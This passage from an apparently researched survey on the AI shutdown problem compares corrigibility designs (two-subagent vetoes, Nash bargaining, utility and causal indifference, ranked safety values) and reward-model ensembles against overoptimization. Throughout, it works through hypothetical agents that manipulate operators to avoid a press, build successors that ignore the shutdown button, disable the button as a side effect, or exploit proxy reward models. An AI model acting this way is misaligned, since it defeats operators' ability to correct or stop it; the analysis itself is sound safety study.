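The do() notation comes from the study of causation and differs from ordinary conditioning. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing its needle down by hand is not. Similarly, the task subagent plans as though something outside the world will set the button to unpressed, whatever anybody does, and the shutdown subagent plans as though the same outside force will set it to pressed. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts, that both reason extremely well, and that the default is not the best possible outcome for either.

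They make three claims about such an AI. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The task subagent is sure that the button will stay unpressed, so it promises to let the shutdown subagent decide everything in the second step if somebody presses it. The shutdown subagent is sure of a press, so it makes the same promise for the case where nobody presses. Each thinks it is giving up nothing. After the bet, the AI pursues *u*₁ if nobody presses the button and *u*₂ if somebody does. This is an extreme case of Critch and Russell's result that weight shifts towards whoever predicts better, because each subagent assigns zero probability to the other's prediction.

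The second claim is that the AI's first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, so the AI keeps its options open. For example, the shutdown subagent would veto building a successor that pursues the task and ignores the button.

The third claim is that the AI won't try to influence the button, because neither subagent thinks anything can influence it. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident in this claim. They worried in particular about bets between the AI and outsiders with normal beliefs about the button.

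### The lock and the successor

Suppose a plan is worth 8 to the task subagent if the button stays unpressed and 2 to the shutdown subagent if somebody presses it, and the true chance of a press is 0.2. A single maximizer that joins the two utility functions, like the one that Soares and colleagues criticized, expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. It can fit a lock that cuts the chance of a press to 0.01 but lowers the plan's value by 1 in either case. With the lock it expects 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1 = 6.94, so it fits the lock. Neither subagent thinks the lock affects the button, so each expects only a loss, from 8 to 7 for the task subagent and from 2 to 1 for the shutdown subagent.

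The table adds two successors that the AI could build to do the work in its place.

| First action | Task subagent expects | Shutdown subagent expects | Single maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Plan with lock | 7 | 1 | 6.94 |
| Successor that ignores the button | 10 | −1 | 7.8 |
| Successor that obeys the button | 9 | 2 | 7.6 |

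The single maximizer builds the successor that ignores the button. The shutdown subagent vetoes that successor because its own payoff would be −1, which is worse than the default. The subagents can agree on the obedient successor, which both find at least as good as the plan.

The vetoes alone do not rule out the lock, since 7 and 1 are both better than 0. The subagents reject the lock because they can negotiate a plan without it that is better for both. The design therefore needs both vetoes and subagents that bargain well.

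The veto also guarantees the shutdown subagent only as much expected utility as it gets from the default. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the task subagent, so that the AI mainly does its task while remaining able to shut down. If the task subagent had all the bargaining power, it could propose a lottery with a two-thirds chance of building the successor that ignores the button and a one-third chance of building the obedient one. The shutdown subagent's expected utility would be 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, which is no worse than the default, so it would have no reason to veto. With these numbers, the AI could meet the condition in the second claim and still have a two-thirds chance of building a successor that resists shutdown.

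### A maximizer with a fixed belief about the button

Since the subagents can sign contracts, the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that together they will act like a single maximizer. Wentworth accepted this in the comments. The combined agent maximizes

(1 − *w*) · E[*u*₁ | do(button = unpressed)] + *w* · E[*u*₂ | do(button = pressed)],

where *w* is the shutdown subagent's share of the weight. This is how an agent would choose if it thought that somebody would press the button with probability *w* whatever it did. If *w* is 0.2, the plan is worth 6.8 and the plan with the lock is worth 5.8. As Wentworth pointed out, that probability mostly reflects how much bargaining power each subagent has, and not the evidence about the button.

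The design therefore doesn't need a lasting preferential gap. The combined agent may have complete preferences, and a belief that no evidence can change keeps it from giving anything up for the lock. Thornley's agent, by contrast, is supposed to know that it could affect the button and still have no reason to give anything up to do so.

One reader asked why the subagents wouldn't sign the contract that manipulates the button in the 100 runs. The task subagent could offer to turn some poor results into shutdowns in return for turning some shutdowns into good results. Wentworth replied that betting all its influence on the button looks like pure gain to each subagent, so both will make that bet anyway, and any further deal has to look good to both of them after it. The task subagent already expects to control everything in the second step, so it doesn't need the shutdown subagent's permission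 there.

The do() notation is essential to this. Another reader imagined three equally likely cases. In the first, somebody presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both cases are worth 0 to both subagents. In the third, the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. Suppose the subagents used ordinary conditioning, so that the task subagent looked only at cases with an unpressed button and the shutdown subagent only at cases with a pressed one. If they agreed to leave the button unpressed in the third case, the task subagent would average 0 and 6 and expect 3, while the shutdown subagent would expect 0. If they agreed to press it, the task subagent would expect 0 and the shutdown subagent −3. Both would expect more from keeping the button unpressed after a win, so they would agree to control it.

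With do(), the task subagent sets the button to unpressed in all three cases and expects 2 whatever the AI does in the third. The shutdown subagent likewise expects −2, so neither has a reason to control the button. The reader accepted that the example had relied on ordinary conditioning. Soares and colleagues had found a related problem, in which an agent arranges for bad news to coincide with a press because its calculations leave out the cases where the button is pressed.

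### Choosing the default

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default the most important problem that their design adds. The default should not be too bad by human standards, but the shutdown subagent must also be able to do better than the default, or it will veto everything else. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but if *u*₂ simply rewards inactivity, doing nothing already gets the highest possible score, so the AI will never do anything.

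A reader suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent an extra point. The task subagent could then promise that action if the button is pressed, which it thinks will never happen, in return for more freedom in the first step. Something like this might work in the toy problem, but it doesn't help where inactivity is dangerous, as it would be for an AI flying a plane. Another commenter thought finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the shutdown problem itself.

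If the default were worth 2 to the shutdown subagent instead of 0, the subagent would veto the lots, which are worth 0 to it, but could still accept the obedient successor. If the default were worth 3, it would veto every action in the table. A default worth more to the shutdown subagent gives more protection but leaves the AI fewer ways to be useful.

Thornley raised the difficulty that the shutdown subagent can veto investments the operators would want. Suppose the default gives the AI's goals a value of 0 in every period, while an investment gives −1 in the first period and 10 in each later period. If the AI's goals are close enough to the operators' goals, the operators would want it to invest unless an early shutdown is likely. But the shutdown subagent is sure the AI will shut down after the first period, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment.

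Wentworth answered that the veto depends on what *u*₂ measures. The numbers in Thornley's example are values for the task, and the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, which need not count a loss of 1 on the task as a loss. If *u*₂ scores only how well the AI shuts down, the shutdown subagent won't object to the investment, but for the same reason it won't object if the AI wastes resources or leaves a project in a dangerous state just before the button is pressed. If *u*₂ also counts these things, the subagent will veto some worthwhile investments unless the task subagent can offer something in exchange.

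### Acting on false beliefs

Thornley also objected that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. Such a mistake might be hard to build in, and it might spread to the subagent's other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback. In answer to a similar worry, he said that the subagents need not actually hold the false belief. The intervention applies to the planning part of the system, so a subagent may know that people sometimes press the button and still plan as though the outcome were already fixed. That reduces the risk that the error spreads, but the subagent still acts as if it held the false belief.

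Outsiders can exploit those actions. An early comment pointed out that the AI will bet heavily that the button has nothing to do with whether a human presses it. Suppose that a human presses the button with probability 0.2 and the button always registers this correctly. An outsider sells a ticket that pays £1 if the human and the button disagree. The task subagent is certain that the button will be unpressed, so it expects a disagreement whenever the human presses and values the ticket at 20p. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will be pressed, so it expects a disagreement whenever the human doesn't press and values the ticket at 80p. Both would agree to buy the ticket for 10p, although it will never pay out.

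Wentworth didn't consider this fatal, since he expected any AI that accepts correction to be inefficient in some way. He suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs, doesn't care what the AI does, and only tries to profit from the AI's internal betting. Its trades would move the prices until they matched the evidence. But this subagent would know that the button responds to events and would hold bets on it, so it might have reason to influence the button. Wentworth had no argument for or against this possibility.

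Neither subagent protects the button. Wentworth confirmed to one reader that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing it, because that subagent expects the button to be pressed regardless. The design removes the motive to disable the button at a loss, but the AI would still be willing to disable it as a side effect of something useful. If the lock in the example saved 1 instead of costing 1, the subagents would expect 9 and 3, and both would want it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their AI makes no effort to keep the button working or the operators alive, and wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill them.

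One commenter thought that the bet could make matters worse. Having staked everything on the button, both subagents want to read it correctly, and people might cut its wires or block the camera that watches it. Both subagents might therefore want to put the button in a guarded vault with no humans nearby. Wentworth had seen the interest in accurate readings as an advantage, because it gives the AI a reason to keep the button's signal intact and pass it on to any copies it makes. The commenter and Wentworth are both right, because the subagents protect everything that depends on the button but neglect whatever determines its state. Having the subagents treat the signal as fixed, instead of the button, doesn't help. Another commenter noted that they might then leave out the wiring when they copied themselves, since they would expect the signal to arrive anyway.

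### More than one chance to press

Wentworth and Lorell add subagents to extend the design to a button that people can press at any time. For each time *T* at which the first press could come, one subagent maximizes *u*₂ on the assumption that it comes then. One more subagent maximizes *u*₁ on the assumption that nobody ever presses the button. If people had one chance an hour to press the button over a day, the AI would have 25 subagents. Each hour without a press would falsify one subagent's assumption, and a press would falsify all the remaining assumptions except that of the subagent for that hour.

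Without this extension, the subagents might agree to discard the button after the first round. A commenter described how the task subagent could propose building a successor that pursues *u*₂ if somebody presses the button in the first round, and otherwise pursues *u*₁ permanently. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will be pressed in the first round, so it has no reason to refuse. If nobody presses it, the successor has no further use for the button and will eventually get rid of it. Someone replied that the basic model has only one opportunity for a press, and the aim is for the AI to behave well on that occasion.

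The reply is correct about the basic model, and the extra subagents address the deal the commenter described. The subagent for a press in the second round expects the successor to ignore that press, so it will veto the deal if ignoring the press leaves it worse off than the default. But this again protects only against outcomes worse than the default, and only at times that have their own subagent.

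Wentworth and Lorell hoped to use the same method for other kinds of control, with one subagent for each sequence of instructions that people might give. Each additional yes-or-no instruction doubles the number of subagents, so ten instructions would require 1,024. A commenter objected that with so many subagents, at least one is almost certain to veto any given plan. If each of 1,000 subagents independently vetoed one plan in a hundred, only about one plan in 23,000 would pass.

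Another commenter answered that subagents for neighbouring times would be nearly alike, so their vetoes would not be independent. As the times get closer together, a single procedure that averages over all the subagents might be able to replace them. The objector found this plausible for the shutdown button, but not for requests as varied as building a fusion plant and baking a chocolate cake.

### Subagents that won't negotiate

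The argument assumes that the subagents bargain to settle their differences. Each subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share, which makes it hard to give most of the bargaining power to the task subagent. Wentworth and Lorell did not specify a bargaining procedure. A later post, *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, examines a standard one. One commenter suggested vetoes that work only some of the time, but thought they would probably break the rest of the design.

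A subagent might also stop bargaining and act on its own. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they set aside, and a commenter said the subagents would have an incentive to murder each other before the button settles their bet. In the example, the task subagent could get 10 by acting alone to build the successor that ignores the button, but at most 9 from the committee without drawing lots. The shutdown subagent's veto prevents this. The task subagent would gain from removing that veto only at the first step, because it expects to have full control afterwards. The same commenter added that the balance might fail if one subagent became much smarter than the other. A design like this therefore needs some barrier that keeps the subagents from acting outside the committee, which the proposal doesn't provide.

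## 2024 to 2026: other ways to combine a task goal and a shutdown goal

In Wentworth and Lorell's design, each subagent vetoes any plan that is worse for it than the default, but the vetoes don't determine which of the remaining plans the AI follows. A formula that merges the two goals always selects a plan. Several such formulas exist, some older than the two-subagent design.

### Multiplying the two goals

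The mathematician John Nash set four requirements for how two parties should settle on one outcome. The outcome should not change if either party's utilities are rescaled, the parties' names are swapped, or options they would have rejected are removed. No other available outcome should be better for one party without being worse for the other. The only rule that meets all four is to choose the outcome with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

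With cheese as the default, the products of John's and David's utility gains are 2 for mushroom, 3 for anchovy, 6 for pepperoni and 16 for sausage. Multiplying David's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. Nash's rule therefore ranks the options that the committee leaves unranked, without comparing the two men's utility scales.

In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, posted on 25 January 2024, A.H. applied Nash bargaining to the shutdown button. The agent maximizes the expected value of a task utility multiplied by a shutdown utility, both between 0 and 1. The shutdown utility is 0 if somebody presses the button and the agent carries on, so the product is 0 however well the task goes. The agent therefore shuts down when told, provided the task utility is still above 0 after a shutdown. If it isn't, obeying and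 disobeying both score 0.

The agent still has reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the shutdown utility is 1 unless the agent ignores a press, and the task is worth 0.8 if the agent finishes and 0.2 if it shuts down early. With an even chance of a press, the expected value of the task is 0.5. If the agent puts some effort into calming its operators, the task is worth 0.05 less in both cases, but the chance of a press falls to 0.3. The expected value is then 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.57, so the agent manipulates them. With the same loss of 0.05, manipulation raises the expected value whenever it brings the chance of a press below about 42%.

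Adjusting the shutdown utility only replaces one bad incentive with another, as Soares and colleagues found when they combined the two goals without multiplying them. If the designers set the shutdown utility to 0.1 when nobody presses the button, finishing the task scores 0.08 and shutting down after a press scores 0.2, so the agent gains from provoking a press. A.H. expected the problem to remain if one subagent had more bargaining power.

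A.H. suspected that the trouble came from the combined agent being a utility maximizer, and suggested looking for a bargaining rule that avoids this. Nash's rule does, because it multiplies the two parties' expected utilities, whereas A.H.'s agent multiplies the utilities of each outcome and then takes the expectation. But Nash's rule does worse in this example, because the subagents would agree to ignore the button occasionally. If the agent always obeys, they expect utilities of 0.5 and 1, with a product of 0.5. If it ignores one press in six and finishes the task for a utility of 0.8, they expect 0.55 and about 0.917, with a higher product of 0.504.

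Wentworth replied that the main thing missing from A.H.'s version was the do() operations, which fix the subagents' beliefs and so remove the incentive to manipulate the button. The example supports this. With those operations, manipulating the operators has only a downside, like the lock in the last section. It lowers the product from 0.8 to 0.75, and ignoring presses no longer gains the task subagent anything. The formula only determines how the subagents divide the remaining gains.

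Thornley's 2025 agent, which has no second goal, also refuses to manipulate the operators, because giving up 0.05 to do so would make both the shorter run and the longer run worse.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An AI that was indifferent to this would have no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a formula in 2015. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets the task utility *u*₁. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility *u*₂ plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

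correction(*a*) = E[*u*₁ | unpressed; *a*] − E[*u*₂ | pressed; *a*]

The correction makes every first action worth the same whether or not a press follows. In the example above, leaving the operators alone is worth 0.8 in both cases and manipulating them is worth 0.75 in both, so the agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told, because its actions after the press can't change the correction.

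However, the agent will also give up nothing to keep its shutdown behaviour working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If software that ignores the shutdown button takes slightly fewer resources to write, the agent will write that version.

| Software | Task utility if unpressed | Shutdown utility if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
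|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the button | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses on shutdown, so the agent writes the cheaper software. It would do so no matter how small the saving or how dangerous the machinery.

The formula also rewards the agent for managing the news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this. It does in the coin example, because an agent that assumes the button is unpressed whatever the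 coin shows expects 5 with or without the arm.

### Causal indifference

Taylor (2016), in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a way to build that assumption into the agent's goals. Very rarely, a mechanism jams the button, and equally rarely it presses the button itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never learns whether the mechanism acted. Its utility function counts only the rare cases, scoring the task when the mechanism jams the button and shutdown when the mechanism presses it. Since the agent can't affect the button in those cases, it has no reason to push the button or guard it.

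Apart from a constant factor, Taylor's agent maximizes the same weighted sum as Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents once they have signed their contracts. The designer sets the weights of Taylor's agent directly, whereas the subagents bargain over theirs. Taylor's agent also needs no false beliefs. It knows that the button usually works but doesn't care about the cases where it does. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* favoured this feature of the earlier approaches. But both designs behave the same way, and both make the bad bets described in the last section.

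Vetoes can block plans that a weighted sum would allow. In the last section's example, Taylor's agent with a weight of 0.2 on shutdown would build the successor that ignores the button, as the single maximizer did. A shutdown subagent with a veto would block any plan that was certain to build that successor. To get the same result, the designer of Taylor's agent would have to lower the successor's shutdown score from −1 to below −2.

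Taylor's second problem concerns what people do when the button fails. Suppose the operators try to press it half the time and, finding it jammed, destroy the AI with explosives, reducing the task's value to zero. If the button is jammed, the agent expects 0.4 for the task. If it first talks the operators out of wanting to stop it, giving up 0.05 to do so, it expects 0.75. So it has a motive to manipulate them even though it doesn't care about the button. Wentworth and Lorell's task subagent has the same motive, since it also plans for cases in which people try to press the button but it stays unpressed. Taylor considered telling people not to use other means of stopping the AI, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

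Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, assess both kinds of indifference by what they do for the person in charge. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
- It is cautious, meaning that on average the person would not fall below a neutral level of utility if it stopped. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

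Such an agent never leaves the person below the neutral level on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. The overall result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and because the agent is cautious, always stopping would leave the person at or above neutral on average.

Carey and Everitt proved that utility indifference achieves a weaker form of this, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur, if it can always still obey after its first action. Causal indifference achieves the full form and requires only that some obedient policy exists and that the penalty for not shutting down is large enough. But both results assume that an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which it doesn't. An AI earns a small task reward for manipulating its operator,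 who wants it to shut down half the time. Once manipulated, the operator may fail to ask, which lowers their utility by 4. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator, whose average utility is then −1/4, no better than if the AI had shut down.

An agent that is indifferent to the shutdown button has no motive to manipulate people in order to control it, but it also has no reason to avoid manipulation that helps with its task. Carey and Everitt instead propose maximizing the task reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. This is sound by construction, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. As they point out, a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximize it directly.

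An agent can also meet the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 and still be less open to correction than one would like. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs agents that meet all five and discusses such a case.

### Ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the subagents' vetoes with a ranking. In each round, the agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve its action, or shut itself down. It has five utility functions, from highest priority to lowest:

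1. Deference gives 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked.
2. Switch access subtracts any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact subtracts the average change that the agent causes in a range of other measures, such as whether the power supply survives.
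5. Task usefulness lies between −*B* and *B*.

Under a strict ranking, a lower value matters only when the options tie on every higher one. Nayebi gets this effect from an ordinary weighted sum by setting the weights far enough apart. If *B* is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the deference term by 68, while truthfulness, low impact and the task can together add back at most 67. According to Nayebi's theorem, waiting also leaves the switch intact, so the agent always waits.

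The agent has complete preferences and, as in Harsanyi's theorem, a fixed set of weights. Only the human has a veto. The drawbacks are that the agent must ask before every action, however trivial, and that its guarantee of benefit assumes the human refuses whenever refusing is better. Carey and Everitt's definition made the agent responsible for keeping the human vigilant, whereas Nayebi relies on truthfulness and low impact to stop the agent from talking the human into approval.

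Soares and colleagues had objected to designs of this kind ten years earlier. They argued that an agent penalized for deception or for blocking the button would still search for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi answers that the low-impact value blocks true but misleading statements when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because one of the suggested impact measures is whether anyone could still reach the switch, and a one-sided but true argument for leaving the switch alone need not change that.

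Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the chance that the agent misbehaves when it has learned its values with small errors, but the bound is weak. If the agent's measure of deference is off by up to 0.01 and everything else is exact, the weights above give a bound of about 15, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. With the same error and a smallest impact penalty of 0.1, no choice of weights brings the bound below 60%.

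The theorem for many rounds is even more restrictive. It discounts each later round by a factor γ, and requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round. The margin for low impact is smaller than that value's own weight, and the largest score is more than four times that weight, because it also includes three larger weights. The theorem therefore applies only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one. This limit holds for any weights, so widening the gaps between them as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, does not remove it. The guarantee that humans benefit over many rounds is even less useful, because it requires the task to reach exactly its maximum value in every safe round.

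Any agent that Nayebi's agent creates inherits the five values. If an attacker overwrites them, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. Checking whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps is feasible.

In the 2025 version, Nayebi proposed ways to measure the values in language models, such as estimating deference from the probability of a stop token and checking truthfulness against retrieved documents. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi writes that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. Neither version includes an experiment. A.H.'s post is also purely theoretical, and Wentworth and Lorell did not test their two-subagent design when they proposed it.

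Pressing the button and checking whether the agent stops would not be a sufficient test. A.H.'s agent would pass because it obeys every press, even though it would already have spent resources to make a press less likely. A useful test would also need to let agents spend resources to change the chance of a press, build a successor that ignores the button and takes fewer resources to build, and gain by misleading the operator. Utility indifference should fail on the successor, and both kinds of indifference should fail on the operator, so the results could distinguish these designs.

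## 2023 to 2026: ensembles of reward models as committees

The shutdown designs described so far are theoretical, but researchers have built and tested another kind of committee, made up of reward models. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores so that one model's mistakes do less damage. Whether an ensemble behaves like a committee of subagents depends on how the developers combine the scores.

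### Optimizing against one reward model

To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the model's scores to fit these choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the score of *a* minus the score of *b*.

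A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the answer, and a lead of two points means 88%.

The policy is the language model that developers are improving, and they have two main ways to raise its scores. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy as it was before this training. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability.

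Either method also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on the labels. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score was close to

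*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

Simple random noise in the proxies' scores can't explain the decline. If the gold score and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, answers with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average, though by less than the proxy suggested. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data. It also cites evidence of the same rise and fall when developers train a policy directly on people's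 preferences, without a reward model.

### Three ways to combine scores, and a veto

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used ensembles to prevent the decline. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model may get a low score from another. They compared three rules:

- Mean optimization uses the average of the scores.
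- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores times a weight that the developers choose.

Each rule gives every answer a single number, so it ranks all answers and leaves no preferential gaps. A true committee compares a new answer with a reference, such as an answer from the reference policy, and accepts the new answer only if every model scores it higher. Suppose three models score a reference answer and two new ones, Y and W, as follows.

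| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| W | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The worst-case rule picks W. Halving all of the first model's scores doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but that model now gives the reference 0.5, Y 0.75 and W 0.65. These are the lowest scores for each answer, so the worst-case rule now picks Y. The committee accepts both Y and W before and after the change, because every model still scores them above the reference. It has no preference between the two, since the first model scores Y higher and the others score W higher.

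W still has the highest average score after the halving, but Y would overtake it if the first model's scores doubled. Such differences in scale can easily arise, for example because a model trained on less consistent judgements will learn smaller gaps between answers.

After the halving, the worst-case rule can even choose an answer that two of the three models score below the reference. For example, it would choose an answer with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over both Y and W.

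In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out a further difficulty with worst-case optimization. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits people's choices. If each model has its own constant, the lowest of their scores means nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A committee doesn't need this correction, because a constant raises the scores of the new answer and the reference equally.

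The worst-case rule becomes a veto if it uses each model's gain over the reference, because the lowest gain is positive exactly when every model approves. Rescaling a model doesn't change which answers are accepted, but it can change which accepted answer ranks first. In the original table, the lowest gain is 0.3 for W and 0.1 for Y, so W ranks first. Dividing the first model's scores by four reduces W's lowest gain to 0.075 and leaves Y's at 0.1, so Y ranks first.

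The penalty for disagreement departs from unanimity in the other direction, because it can reject an answer that every model scores above the reference. Suppose three models give an answer scores of 1.1, 1.1 and 5. The average is 2.4 and the variance is 3.38, so with a weight of 0.5 on the variance the combined score is 0.71, below the reference's score of 1. A developer might reasonably distrust the 5, but the other two scores are also above 1.

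Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a cost for doing so. The resulting score is

−β log(average of e^(−*r*/β)),

where *r* is a member's score and β sets the cost. A very large β gives the average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. The penalty for disagreement, with a weight of 1/(2β), is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Otherwise it can be too harsh. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. With a weight of 3, the penalty produces −1.32, lower than any model's score, whereas the full formula gives −0.73.

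Whether to prefer a ranking or a veto depends partly on what the members disagree about. John and David want different pizzas, so adding their utilities requires a rate of exchange. Reward models trained on the same judgements all estimate the same thing, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives their points a common meaning. They are more like Bewley's subagents, who share aims but differ in beliefs. This makes averaging easier to defend than for John and David, provided the models are well calibrated. It also strengthens the complaint that unanimity ignores the size of a disagreement.

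### What the experiments of 2023 found

Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of the 2022 experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, because human annotators often disagree. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data from the same pretrained network. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

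In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's average still led to a decline in the gold score, but the other two rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

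Variance among the members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, it grew by about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on the average score, but by only about 20% with the penalty for disagreement. The policy trained on the average score had apparently found answers that some members overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues came to a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that members built on the same pretrained network would be too alike. They pretrained five networks on text from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each network saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times to predict preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. They combined these into two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning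 ensemble share one pretrained network, while members of a pretraining ensemble each have their own.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted people's preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% of the time if they didn't.

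The next table gives results for the largest models in best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* = 64 for summaries and 32 for conversational replies. A win means that an even larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the reference policy.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, wins | Conversation, wins |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
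| Pretraining ensemble, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The worst-case rule did worse than averaging here, though it did slightly better in the summary task with the smallest models. Hahami and colleagues say it is weaker because it discards everything except the minimum.

The difference between the two kinds of ensemble was largest in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how the evaluator's average score changed as they relaxed the KL penalty, using the conversation task and the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averaged its members' rewards.

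| Weight of KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward barely matters. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the fine-tuning ensemble, while the pretraining ensemble declines much less. A more diverse committee therefore allows more optimization before quality falls, but does not prevent the decline.

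The larger reward model used as the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore checked the results with PaLM 2, a different language model that was not trained on that data. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single models but showed a larger decline during reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues probably saw less of a problem partly because their wrong labels were random, which gave the five models no common bias to learn.

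### Cheaper ensembles

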